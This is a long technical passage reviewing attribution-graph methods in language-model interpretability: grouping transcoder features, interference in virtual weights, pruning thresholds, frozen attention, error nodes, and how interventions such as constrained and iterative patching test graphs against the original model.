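Features with the same role and the same name form a supernode. This makes the "synergy" problem more manageable, because a feature has to behave consistently only across the probes, not in other texts. But the probes come from concepts in the original prompt, so they are unlikely to reveal a feature's unrelated meanings, and the label is valid only for that family of prompts.

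Birardi and Paulo tested their groups on Gemma-2-2B with 44,596 interventions. To change an answer from one state's capital to another's, they suppressed the features labelled for the first state and amplified those for the second. They did the same for three other kinds of question. As controls, they used random features from the same layers, and the features with the most influence in the graph. The table gives the percentage of swaps that produced the intended answer:

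| Question | Swaps tried | Labelled groups | Random features | Most influential features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a city's state | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Author of a character's book | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Founder of a product's company | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| First name of a painting's artist | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

The labels clearly identify features that matter for the answer, but the results are less informative about the steps in between. For each swap, Birardi and Paulo tried seven combinations of city, state and capital features (or their equivalents) at various strengths, and counted the best result. Some combinations include the answer features, so a swap could succeed by promoting the new capital without using the state.

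Birardi and Paulo could compare their groups with human ones only on the Dallas graph. With Dallas as the target, their groups changed the answer to "Austin" for 40 of the other 49 states, and the human groups did so for 38. Their simplified graph accounted for 53% of the prompt's influence on the output, compared with 30% for the human one. But it had a large advantage on this measure because it contained 458 features, while the human one contained 21. They tuned their thresholds on pilot examples and did not test how sensitive the results are to them. They used only one model, and all four tasks involve two-step factual recall in English.

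### Grouping by causes and effects

Arora and colleagues give each unit an attribution profile with two lists. One measures how much each prompt token contributed to the unit's activity, and the other how much the unit contributed to the logit of each leading answer. They used MLP neurons, but the method also works with transcoder features.

Two units get a high similarity score only if they match on both lists, because Arora and colleagues combine the input and output similarities with a harmonic mean. If the input similarity is 0.9 and the output similarity is 0, the harmonic mean is 0, while an ordinary average would be 0.45. They also treat negative similarities as 0, so the score keeps a neuron that promotes "Austin" apart from one that suppresses it, even if "Dallas" activates both.

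To check for cancellation, they counted pairs of neurons in the same group that had opposite effects on every answer measured. When they divided the neurons for questions about capitals into 64 groups, their method produced almost no such pairs. With k-means, a standard clustering method, 10.3% of pairs within groups were opposed.

The groups also had sensible effects. On the Dallas prompt, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Switching off a group labelled "capital city first token" made it answer "Texas". Switching off one labelled "Dallas Texas" lowered "Austin" to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. But judging by its label, this group seems to mix the city with the state. If Dallas and Texas are in the same node, the graph can't show a step between them. The researchers also have to choose the number of groups in advance, so they partly decide how many steps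 a graph can have.

### Grouping with a language model

Patel and colleagues use a simpler method. They have GPT-5 mini describe each feature from five passages that activate it, and sort the descriptions into groups. Each graph costs between a few cents and about 60 cents. On 15 graphs that people had annotated, they measured whether a language model could pick out a group's member from ten feature descriptions. It succeeded 93.4% of the time for the automatic groups and 66.6% for the human ones. When the automatic groups were closer in size to the human ones, the success rate was about 81%.

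This comparison favours the automatic groups because GPT-5 mini formed them by matching descriptions, which is also what the test measures. A person might include the "synergy" feature because of its role on the prompt, which would lower the human group's score. On a test that used passages of text instead of descriptions, the two kinds of groups scored about the same.

Patel and colleagues also tested their method on 100 questions about the capital of the state or country containing a place. It found a group for the intermediate state or country in 97 cases. In two others the relevant features were in the graph but the method missed them, and in one they were absent. GPT-5 mini receives the prompt and the model's leading predictions when it forms groups, so it could be grouping features to fit the expected step. However, suppressing these groups generally made the right answer less likely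 and doubling their activity made it more likely, so the groups affect the answer.

The method did worse on arithmetic, where its labels were too coarse to show the known structure. It ignores a feature's layer, token position and edges, so it would have difficulty distinguishing a feature that looks up a sum from one that represents the result.

### Connections that hold across prompts

Even a well-grouped graph describes only one prompt. To find rules that hold across prompts, researchers would like to read the connections between features directly. One candidate measure of a connection is the weight of the residual-direct route, which is the same for every prompt but leaves out connections through attention. Researchers call it a virtual weight because the model has no single parameter for it. They write it as $V_{ij}$ for a source feature $i$ and a target feature $j$.

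Many virtual weights are large but useless. When Ameisen and colleagues listed the strongest connections of a "say a game name" feature, a few made sense, including one to a feature for ultimate frisbee, but many involved unrelated concepts. They attribute these unrelated connections to interference.

Interference follows from superposition. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, demonstrate it with a small network that has to copy its input while passing it through fewer dimensions:

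$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^{\top} h + b) .$$

The virtual weights from inputs to outputs are the entries of $W^{\top}W$. The task needs only a connection from each feature to itself. But if the network arranges five features in two dimensions like the corners of a regular pentagon, each feature has a weight of 1 to itself and, because the features share the space, extra weights of about 0.31 to its two neighbours and about −0.81 to the other two.

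Olah and colleagues consider two definitions of an interference weight. In the first, interference is the difference between the observed weights and the ideal weights for the task. In the second, a weight is interference if removing it alone doesn't increase the loss, the quantity that training is designed to minimise.

They then trained two networks with 100 features in 20 dimensions from different random starting points. The weights the task needs were clearly positive in both networks, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. In a more complex toy model, with 128 features in 16 dimensions and connections between different features, real and interference weights overlapped in size. Ignoring small weights would therefore remove some real connections and keep some false ones.

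Olah and colleagues describe the work as preliminary. Applying their definitions to every weight in a large model would also take too much computation, since ten million features form tens of trillions of pairs.

### Correcting weights by co-activation

A cheaper approach is to check which features fire together. Expected residual attribution (ERA) multiplies a virtual weight by the source's average activity, counting only tokens on which the target is active:

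$$V_{ij}^{\text{ERA}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{1}(a_j > 0)\,a_i\big]\,V_{ij} .$$

Here $a_i$ and $a_j$ are the activations of the source and the target, and the average is taken over a large sample of text. If the two never fire together, the result is zero, no matter how large the virtual weight is.

ERA treats weak and strong activations of the target alike, although the weak ones are often polysemantic. Ameisen and colleagues therefore introduced target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA), which gives more weight to tokens on which the target fires strongly:

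$$V_{ij}^{\text{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_j\,a_i]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\,V_{ij} .$$

Suppose a target activates at 10 on ten basketball tokens and at 1 on ninety business tokens. A basketball source and a business source each activate at 2 on their own topic, and both have a virtual weight of 1 to the target. ERA makes the business connection nine times as strong as the basketball one, because there are nine times as many business tokens. TWERA gives about 1.05 for basketball and 0.95 for business, so the connection that matches the target's main meaning is slightly stronger.

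For the "say a game name" feature, sorting by TWERA kept the sensible connections and removed many unrelated ones. But this ranking depends heavily on which features occur together. A virtual weight of 0.01 gets a TWERA of 1 if the source's average activation is 100 when the target is active. Some of the strongest connections by TWERA had extremely small virtual weights.

TWERA also handles inhibition badly. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for known entities suppress "can't answer" features. If a known-entity feature always switches off a "can't answer" feature, the two never fire together, so $\mathbb{E}[a_j a_i]$ is zero and so is TWERA. Complete suppression therefore looks like interference, and a large negative weight between features that never fire together may be important.

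### Interference in a trained language model

Interference also occurs in trained language models. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters and calculated the virtual weights between its tokens, positions, transcoder features and logits, about 331 million of them. The largest direct weight from the token "IN" promotes the output "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. This weight connects an input token directly to an output token, so the transcoder can't have caused it.

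Turner and colleagues measured each weight's effectiveness, or how much it changes the model's output probabilities, and its helpfulness, or how much the loss rises without it. The weight from "IN" to "utions" was harmful and about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". But large weights weren't always misleading, since the largest weights for a feature that responds to Chinese text correctly promoted parts of Chinese characters.

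One feature in this model relies on inhibition to separate line breaks from other whitespace. It fires strongly on line breaks, but its direct weight from the line-break token is only slightly positive. Attention brings it similar input on line breaks and on other whitespace, and strong negative weights from the other whitespace tokens mostly stop it from firing there. A list of its largest positive weights would not show this, because those weights come from token positions, and position information arriving through attention largely cancels their effect.

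Removing the least effective 70% of virtual weights raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats, lowering the probability of the correct token by about 1%. That still left roughly 99 million weights, over thirty times as many as the model has parameters. Nearly half of the weights in a random sample were helpful on average, although many of these effects were too small to distinguish from zero.

Turner and colleagues conclude that better filtering is unlikely to make this model simple enough to read. They think the main problem is the choice of units. For example, the model may treat words according to their language or part of speech, and a description based on individual tokens would then need many separate weights to express one general rule.

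## What pruning, frozen attention and error terms leave out

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from attribution graphs on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Most published case studies come from that quarter, so they make the method look more reliable than it is on an arbitrary prompt. Ameisen and colleagues also say they focused on cases where attention patterns are not central to the computation, because their graphs cannot explain those patterns.

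The transcoder, the frozen attention and the pruning each remove part of the computation before anyone reads the graph, so better labels and groups would not be enough to fix this.

### How closely transcoders reproduce the model

The largest cross-layer transcoder (CLT) for the 18-layer model has 10 million features, with about 88 active on an average token. Its normalised reconstruction error, averaged over the layers, is about 11.5%. The largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, with about 235 active per token, and an error of 21.7%. The graphs for 36 + 59 and the Dallas prompt describe Haiku, where the reconstruction is less accurate.

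The 18-layer model's CLT, running without corrections, matched the model only about 50% of the time, but Ameisen and colleagues had deliberately chosen difficult test prompts. They used only tokens that the model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, which excludes the many tokens that are easy to guess.

*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a study of how Qwen-3 models store and retrieve facts for AI agents, reported much higher figures. The replacement model agreed with the original on 97.3–98.7% of next tokens, depending on model size. The study used the per-layer transcoders from Hanna and Ameisen's planning experiments, which have 163,840 features in each layer.

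The two sets of figures are hard to compare because the prompts are so different. Mao and colleagues' prompts stop partway through a piece of structured output. In one task, the model has just written the label "event" and must choose between ADD, UPDATE, DELETE and NONE. Models are probably confident at many such points, and an error that would change a close prediction can leave a confident one unchanged. If a model gives "coupled" a probability of 40% and "connected" 38%, a small error can reverse their order. The same error would not change the top prediction if the model gave "UPDATE" 99%.

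Mao and colleagues also don't say whether they left out the error corrections. With the corrections included and attention frozen, the two models would agree almost perfectly even if the transcoders were poor. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) evaluates 13 open-source transcoders and describes the ones for Qwen 3 4B as weak.

Reconstruction error is also an imperfect measure because it includes every part of an MLP's output, even parts that don't affect the next token. In Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons in each layer and trained a linear correction for their combined output. This reconstructed the MLP outputs much less accurately than transcoders did, but it kept the model's final probabilities closer to the original's. Adding more terms to the correction improved the reconstruction but not the predictions. An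 error of 21.7% could therefore contain a crucial step or be mostly detail that doesn't affect the answer.

### Two scores for a graph

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much a graph depends on errors. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that starts at the prompt's tokens rather than at error nodes. The completeness score is the share of each node's direct input that comes from features or tokens, averaged across nodes, with more weight given to nodes that have more influence on the output.

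The small Dallas graph can illustrate both scores. It left out whatever activated "Dallas", so suppose that the prompt token supplies all of that input. The token then has an influence of 0.8 on "Austin" and the error node has 0.2, which makes the replacement score 0.8. For completeness, "Austin" has a weight of 1 and gets all its input from features. "Texas" has a weight of 0.8 and gets three quarters of its input from a feature. "Dallas" also has a weight of 0.8 and gets all its input from the token. The score is

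$$\frac{1 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0.75 + 0.8 \times 1}{1 + 0.8 + 0.8} \approx 0.92 .$$

If half the input to "Dallas" came from a second error node, the replacement score would halve to 0.4, while completeness would fall only to 0.77. Completeness would fall less because it also counts the later steps, which the graph explains as well as before.

The replacement score penalises long chains. If each of five steps in a chain gets a tenth of its input from error nodes, completeness is 0.9 but the replacement score is $0.9^5$, or about 0.59. A one-step path with the same error share would score 0.9 on both. A high replacement score may therefore partly reflect a short path.

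Ameisen and colleagues give the graph for the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone". With the largest CLT, the graph's completeness score is 0.80 and its replacement score is 0.61, so 39% of the influence on the answer starts at error nodes.

Neither score measures whether the features work the way the model does. A transcoder with no reconstruction error that stored "Austin" for the whole phrase could score 1 on both.

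### What pruning removes

A full graph is too large to read, so Ameisen and colleagues prune it in two rounds. In the first round, they calculate each node's influence on the possible outputs, giving more weight to likelier outputs. They keep the most influential nodes that together account for about 80% of the total influence.

In the second round, they recalculate influence within the smaller graph. They score each edge by multiplying its share of the target's input by the target's influence, then keep the highest-scoring edges that together make up about 98% of the total. Pruning typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges.

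The researchers describe these thresholds as arbitrary choices that balance detail against readability. The percentages only roughly measure how much of the answer remains after pruning, because a path through several nodes adds to the influence of each one.

They show the effect of different thresholds on a prompt that asks for the rest of a made-up acronym. Here the completeness score treats pruned nodes as errors:

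| Share of node influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Going from 27 nodes to 55 raises completeness by 0.12, but going from 137 to 236 raises it by only 0.04 and gives the reader 99 more nodes to interpret.

Ranking nodes one by one also favours mechanisms that the transcoder concentrates in a few features. Suppose a shortcut passes through one feature with 15% of the total influence. An intermediate step also has 15%, but the transcoder splits it among 30 features with 0.5% each. If these are the weakest features in the graph, the default threshold removes all 30 and keeps the shortcut. In the pruned graph, the model appears to skip the intermediate step, although both routes had the same influence before pruning.

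People simplify the graph further when they draw it. A pruned graph often still contains hundreds of nodes, and a published diagram shows a few groups of them. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to score these diagrams, because they often omit parts that are necessary but dull, such as features that recognise a prompt as a maths problem.

### Choosing features by their effect on the answer

Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026), in *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)*, rank CLT features by comparing a prompt with an altered version of it. Their score for feature $f$ at token $t$ is

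$$S(f,t) = \sum_s \left(\Delta a_f(t)\, W_f^{(s)}\right)^{\top} \nabla_{h_s(t)}\mathcal{L} .$$

$\Delta a_f(t)$ is the difference in the feature's activation between the two prompts, and $W_f^{(s)}$ is the vector the feature writes at site $s$. The gradient $\nabla_{h_s(t)}\mathcal{L}$ measures how sensitive the answer is to a change at that site. A feature gets a high score if its activation differs a lot between the prompts and its output pushes strongly towards or away from the answer.

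They tested the method on CLTs for Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B. In one task, the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". With 100 features chosen by this score, the replacement model's output was about as close to the original's as with 4,000 active features chosen at random. Most active features therefore seem to matter little for this task.

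But 100 features recovered, on average, only 34% of Llama's preference for the correct name and 39% of Gemma's. Using 200 raised these figures to 43% and 55%, and the results for Gemma varied widely.

Chen and colleagues also tried a more direct method, replacing one feature's activity at a time and measuring the effect. On average, only about 185 features in Gemma and 255 in Llama had any effect, so beyond about 200 features, ranking them by effect was no better than selecting them at random. The researchers attribute this to redundant features and to compensation by the rest of the replacement model. A feature may therefore be part of the mechanism even if replacing its activity alone has no effect.

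Other features matter mainly in combination. Chen and colleagues looked for them by measuring how much the joint effect of two features differs from the sum of their separate effects. This method kept a Llama feature for tokens beginning with J that would otherwise have fallen just below the cut-off. This feature strengthened the effect of a later feature for given names but overlapped with a feature specifically for "Jacob". When they took such pairs into account, 50 features reproduced the output about as well as 75 chosen without considering pairs.

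The "Jacob" feature resembles an entry in a lookup table, while the J feature and the given-name feature form a more general route. Chen and colleagues suggest that "Jacob" may be an overfitted backup that appeared when the CLT learned to reconstruct the model. They did not check for a matching unit in the original model, so the lookup entry could belong to either the CLT or the original model.

### Direct edges that hide a procedure

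Researchers could restore what pruning removes from a graph by choosing a higher threshold. Frozen attention is a more serious limitation, because even the unpruned graph leaves out the reasons for an attention pattern.

When a prompt mentions happy visits to Aunt Sally and ends with a second "Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". In the graph, features on the first "Sally" have direct edges to "say Sally" features and to the output. As Ameisen and colleagues point out, the graph shows only that the model said "Sally" because the name appeared earlier.

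Much smaller models are known to solve such prompts by induction. At "Sally", one attention head records that the previous token was "Aunt". When the model reaches the second "Aunt", another head attends to a token with that record and copies that token. Earlier methods could reveal both steps, so Ameisen and colleagues concede that in this respect their graph is a kind of regression.

The procedure in this example has at least two steps and works for names that never followed "Aunt" in training, so the direct edge is not a sign of memorisation. The graph omits these steps because they determine where the model attends, and the graph treats attention as given.

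A multiple-choice question causes the same problem. The prompt asks when the Second World War ended and offers 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. Haiku answers "B", and the graph traces this to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)". The graph leaves out how the model identified 1945 as the right year. Ameisen and colleagues inspected the model manually and found three "correct answer" features that fire on the right option, and interventions showed that these features play a crucial role.

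Attention may also explain why the word "National" has almost no influence in the graph for the made-up acronym "NDAG", while the features for "Digital" and "Analytics" do have influence. The researchers suspect that "National" mainly affects where the model attends.

### Explaining attention by pairs of features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, developed a way to recover some of these missing steps. Before the softmax, a head's attention score is a product of the residual stream at two positions. If one writes each residual stream as a sum of features, the score becomes a sum over pairs:

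$$x_q^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_k = \sum_{i,j} a_i\, a_j \left(d_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, d_j\right) + \text{terms with biases and errors}.$$

An attention head gathers information at the query position $q$ and might attend to the key position $k$. Feature $i$ is active at $q$ and feature $j$ at $k$, with activations $a_i$ and $a_j$ and directions $d_i$ and $d_j$. The pair adds $a_i a_j (d_i^\top W_{QK} d_j)$ to the attention score, where $W_{QK}$ is the head's query-key matrix. If the activations are 2 and 3 and the product in brackets is 0.5, the pair adds 3.

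If 100 features are active at each of two positions, a single attention head has 10,000 feature pairs between them. Researchers therefore sort the pairs by size and look at the largest.

They also need to know which heads carried a given edge. In a transcoder graph, an edge can combine far too many chains of heads to list. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by using sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the residual stream at every layer. Each edge then connects adjacent layers, so they can calculate every head's contribution to it.

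For the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the researchers recovered both steps of the procedure. One group of heads attends from first names back to titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr.", and adds to "Sally" the information that the preceding token was "Aunt". At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. The researchers suppressed the "name of aunt or uncle" features on "Sally", but only in the input these heads use to decide where to attend. The model then stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts.

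They had to make this change in 3–10% of the model's heads. When they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, they needed to change fewer than half as many. Later heads seem to take over when earlier ones stop attending to "Sally", so testing heads one at a time could underestimate their importance.

In the multiple-choice example, certain heads tend to attend to "correct answer" features, especially when the context calls for a choice between options. Suppressing these features on option B and adding them to option A or C changed the model's answer to that option. But the researchers could not fully trace how the model recognised 1945 as correct, because error nodes hid the inputs coming from other positions.

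Haiku also had to say whether a banana is yellow. Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence that it first works out the colour of a banana and then compares it with "yellow", as they had expected. Instead, some heads attend from the colour to "banana" when the two match, and others do so when they don't. The heads that carried the edges explained why the answers differed between the yellow and red versions of the question. The features on "banana" also differed somewhat between the versions, but not in a way that explained the answers.

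The same heads seem to check whether 18 + 5 = 23. The model detects that 18 and 23 are five apart and compares this with the 5 in the sum, apparently without first calculating 18 + 5. An ordinary attribution graph would not reveal this method, because it sums the contributions of all heads.

SAEs don't replace the MLPs, so effects through an MLP are no longer linear and may hold only very close to the original prompt. The calculation also explains attention scores but not the competition between positions that the softmax creates. A head may attend to "Sally" partly because other names scored poorly, and researchers still have to find such cases by hand. In many models, attention also depends on token positions in a way that the residual stream does not record.

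### Giving attention its own units

Another approach replaces attention with sparse units, just as transcoders replace MLPs. One reason is that a model may spread a single attention behaviour over several heads, so individual heads may be no easier to interpret than individual neurons. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) train a substitute called Lorsa (low-rank sparse attention). It has thousands of small heads, only some of which are active at a time, and each writes in a single direction. An active Lorsa head can therefore be a node in a graph, much like a transcoder feature.

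He and several of the other researchers belong to OpenMOSS, a team at Fudan University. In February 2026, the team combined Lorsa with transcoders to form Complete Replacement Models, according to the release notes of its software package *Llamascopium*. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026), in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, announced that the website Neuronpedia could make graphs with a Complete Replacement Model for Qwen3-1.7B.

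The graph for the Dallas prompt shows attention units alongside the features. For each unit, it lists the features, alone and in pairs, that contributed most to its attention. An ordinary graph would show a connection through attention as one direct edge, but this graph can show a step in the middle. If someone made a similar graph for Haiku, it could help explain the shortcut from "Dallas" to "say Austin" in that model's graph.

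But Lorsa is another learned imitation, so it makes its own errors and could attend to the right position for a different reason than the original model does. Kamath and colleagues tried a different sparse replacement for attention before they chose SAEs on the residual stream, and found that errors built up across layers until error nodes dominated the graph. Lorsa may do better, but Lin and colleagues do not report how closely the combined model matches Qwen3-1.7B.

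Another option is to change the model itself. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes further training that makes GPT-2 attend to fewer positions. The researchers trained CLTs for the original and sparse models and compared ten pruned graphs. Accounting for 90% of the attribution took 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer attention heads in the sparse model. This makes attention much easier to trace, but the graphs explain the retrained model, which may no longer solve every task the way the original does.

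### Features that something else switched off

An attribution graph shows only active features, so it cannot show that the model gave an answer because another feature stayed off. For example, Haiku's "can't answer" features are active by default until features for known people suppress them.

Suppose a "can't answer" feature receives 4 from its default inputs and −5 from a "known person" feature. Its total input of −1 is below its threshold, so it is inactive and doesn't appear in the graph. The −5 edge is missing too, so the reader sees how the model produced its answer but not that it might have declined to answer without that edge.

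Researchers can add an inactive feature to the graph if they already suspect that it matters. To find candidates, Ameisen and colleagues compared questions about a known person, Michael Jordan, with questions about an invented one, "Michael Batkin", and focused on features active on at least one prompt from each pair. This works when someone can think of a good comparison, but researchers lose one of the main attractions of the graphs, the ability to explore them without a hypothesis.

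The researchers propose a more automatic search for features that would become active if one other feature were removed. This search would still miss cases where several features suppress the same one, since removing only one of them might leave it inactive.

### Paths that end at an error node

An error node has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so any path traced back from the output stops when it reaches one. In the Dallas graph, an error node supplies a quarter of the input to "Texas". This part of the MLP output must have come from something earlier in the model, and that may well have been "Dallas". If all of it did come from "Dallas", the influence of "Dallas" on the answer would be 1 instead of 0.8, and the two-step route would account for the whole difference.

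Error nodes can also hide whole steps. If the transcoder had failed to capture "Texas" at all, the graph might show an error node and a direct edge from "Dallas", both leading to "Austin". Readers could trace only the direct edge back to the prompt, so the answer would look memorised even if it depended mostly on the hidden step.

In the worst case, almost nothing can be traced. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for malware disguised with scrambled spelling and erratic capital letters, and the model refused. Features related to refusal were active just before its reply, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not tell which parts of the request had activated those features.

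The scrambled text was unlike most of the CLT's training data, which probably explains the poor reconstruction. A larger transcoder might capture more of it. But people disguise requests by writing in unusual ways, so refusals of disguised requests are likely to remain among the harder behaviours to trace.

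## Tests that intervene on the original model

An attribution graph can account for nearly all of an answer and still describe a mechanism the model doesn't use, so researchers test the graph by changing features inside the original model. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), the path from "Texas" to "Austin" is only a hypothesis until someone tests it this way.

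The same paper notes that the features belong to the transcoder, but the effect is measured in the original model's output. To change a feature, researchers add a vector to the original model's activations. If the answer changes, the model must be sensitive to that vector, but it may have no unit of its own that corresponds to the feature.

### Constrained patching

A per-layer feature writes to one layer, so there is only one place to change it. A cross-layer feature writes to many layers, and an edge in the graph adds up several of these outputs. Ameisen and colleagues change them together, with a method they call constrained patching:

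1. Run the model on the prompt and record its attention patterns, its MLP outputs $y^\ell$ and the activation $a_s$ of feature $s$.
2. Choose a factor $M$ by which to multiply the activation, and a last layer $L$ for the change. If $M$ is 0, the feature disappears. If $M$ is −1, its effect reverses.
3. For each layer from the feature's own layer $\ell_s$ up to $L$, calculate a new MLP output:

$$\tilde{y}^\ell = y^\ell + (M-1)\,a_s\,W_{dec,s}^{\ell_s \to \ell} .$$

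4. Run the model again with these outputs in place and with the recorded attention patterns. After layer $L$, the model's MLPs compute their outputs as usual.
5. Apply the transcoder's encoders to the changed residual stream to see how later features responded, and compare the model's answers.

Adding the change to the residual stream at each layer while the model runs can count the feature's effect twice. Suppose the MLP in layer 2 writes 1 in some direction, and the MLP in layer 3 responds to this by writing another 1, for a total of 2. A cross-layer feature in layer 1 reproduces the output of both MLPs by writing 1 to each layer. If both of the feature's writes are added while the model runs, the layer 3 MLP also responds to the first one by writing its own 1, and the total becomes 3.

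To remove the feature, we subtract 1 at layer 2. The real MLP in layer 3 then has nothing to detect, so it writes 0. If we also subtract the feature's 1 at layer 3, that layer contributes −1, and the total falls to −1 instead of 0. Constrained patching gives 0 because it subtracts from the recorded outputs, 1 and 1, without recomputing layer 3. For a feature that writes to many layers, the excess could become large.

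### Iterative patching

Constrained patching, however, ignores reactions within the range. Suppose the changed feature is in layer 1 and $L$ is 5. A feature in layer 3 will respond, but its response can't alter the MLP outputs at layers 4 and 5, because the researcher has set them. If $L$ is the model's last layer, the researcher has set every MLP output, and the experiment can't test how the MLPs respond.

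Iterative patching lets later features respond to the change. After changing a feature, the researcher uses the transcoder to recalculate the next layer's features from their new input, and repeats this up to layer $L$. The original model then computes the remaining layers from the resulting residual stream.

Iterative patching captures more of the feature's effect, but the reactions within the range come from the transcoder. If the transcoder uses a lookup table where the model calculates, so will this part of the test. Errors can also build up through repeated encoding and decoding. Ameisen and colleagues therefore prefer constrained patching for checking edges. The library described by Hanna and colleagues uses iterative patching by default and offers constrained patching and direct-effects patching as alternatives. Two studies that suppress the same feature may therefore be measuring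 different things.

### Results that agree almost automatically

Suppose a researcher tests the chain "Dallas" → "Texas" → "say Austin" by suppressing "Dallas" with attention frozen. The activity of "Texas" will fall almost automatically, because the experiment uses the same decoder vectors, frozen attention weights and encoder vector that determine the edge between the two features. Ameisen and colleagues point out that the experiment is guaranteed to agree with the edge if the intervention's range of layers extends to the layer where the target feature reads. They would agree even if neither feature corresponded to anything in the model.

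The real test of the graph is what happens downstream of the intervention. The model's own MLPs receive the changed input, and their output may or may not match what one would expect from the "Texas" features. If it does, the activation of "say Austin" should fall and the model should become less likely to answer "Austin".

Even then, a drop in "say Austin" isn't enough to confirm the chain, because "say Austin" may also have a direct edge from "Dallas". Suppose it receives 1 from "Dallas" directly and 3 through "Texas". If the chain is real, removing "Dallas" should lower its input by about 4. A drop of only 1 would be evidence against the chain, but a researcher who checked only for a drop would call the test a success.

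This makes stored answers hard to test. Suppose a single transcoder feature stores "Austin" for the whole phrase. Suppressing that feature at every layer it writes to will make the model less likely to answer "Austin", whether or not the model itself stores the answer that way. These interventions are therefore better at refuting multi-step paths than direct ones.

### Does influence predict the effect of removing a feature?

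Most interventions test one path on one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues also tested their 18-layer model more systematically by removing each feature in turn on a sample of 20 prompts and measuring how much the model's output probabilities changed. A feature's influence score predicted this change best, followed by its direct edge to the output and then its activation. The multi-step paths in a graph therefore contain information that the direct edges lack.

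They then measured effects on other features, averaging over 20 prompts. They removed each feature with constrained patching, in its own layer and the next two, and recorded the relative change in every later feature. The Spearman correlation between these changes and the influence scores was 0.72, where 1 means both rank the feature pairs in the same order and 0 means the rankings are unrelated. Few pairs had high influence but no effect, or the reverse.

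This is good evidence that influence is a useful guide to which features matter to each other, but weaker evidence that the graph correctly describes how they interact. A correlation between rankings doesn't test the size of an effect, and because the researchers used absolute values, an effect in the wrong direction counted as agreement. The correlation also includes pairs only a layer or two apart, where the experiment allowed little besides the direct effect, so it could be lower for the long chains that most need testing.

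*DifFRACT* reports a similar test on the image model FLUX.1[schnell], using per-layer transcoders. Removing one feature at a time gave correlations between predicted and actual effects comparable to the one for the language model, although the procedures were not identical. In both tests, the correlation does not show whether the predicted effects were the right size.

### How the two models respond to the same change

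Ameisen and colleagues also tested the local replacement model as a whole. They made the same change in the replacement model and the original, with attention frozen in both. At each later layer, they subtracted the activations from a run without the change to get its net effect in each model, then compared the two effects.

The paper reports tests with three kinds of change: one in a random direction, one in a direction that a feature responds to, and one to an earlier feature. It describes the third as the most realistic, because the model may barely use a random direction, and the replacement model is especially sensitive to the direction a feature responds to.

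One layer after the change, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised mean squared error of about 0.4. Cosine similarity measures how closely the directions of two vectors match, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. A more detailed breakdown for the CLT with 10 million features gives cosine similarities of 0.6–0.8, depending on the layer and the kind of change.

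If the error is relative to the size of the real effect, a cosine similarity of 0.8 implies an error of at least $1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$, whatever the length of the prediction. The average error of about 0.4 is close to this minimum, which suggests that after one layer the replacement model gets the size of the effect roughly right, and that most of the error is in the direction of the predicted effect.

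Errors in direction grow gradually over later layers, while errors in size can become very large. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that frozen normalisation causes much of the error in size, because the divisor no longer grows with the residual stream.

Larger dictionaries reconstruct activations better, but they did not solve the problem. The largest ones responded slightly less faithfully to changes in earlier features, and their errors in magnitude grew more over several layers.

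Per-layer transcoders and cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) had broadly similar cosine similarities. The per-layer transcoders had lower error one layer after the change, but the largest per-layer transcoders' error grew slightly faster over several layers. Cross-layer features may do better over longer distances because they allow shorter paths, with fewer steps at which errors can build up.

These results support claims about effects a few layers away much better than claims about long chains. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their case studies tested the graphs only coarsely. They usually changed whole supernodes and checked whether other supernodes and the answer moved in the expected direction.

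### Why removing a feature may not be enough

Setting a feature to zero often doesn't change the answer, even when the feature is thought to cause it. Researchers then have to push the feature to a negative multiple of its normal activity. When they add a feature that was inactive, they often have to make it much stronger than it normally gets.

Ameisen and colleagues suspect that their interventions capture only part of each mechanism. Suppose the model represents Texas with a strength of 10, and the features in the "Texas" group account for 6 of that. The other 4 may be in error nodes or in features that the researcher left out. Setting the group to zero leaves 4, which may be enough to produce "Austin". Setting the group to −1 times its normal activity brings the total to −2. Constrained patching can also miss part of a feature's output, because it doesn't change what the feature writes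 after layer $L$.

Negative values can therefore make up for an incomplete group, but large negative values can put the model in a state that never occurs in ordinary text.

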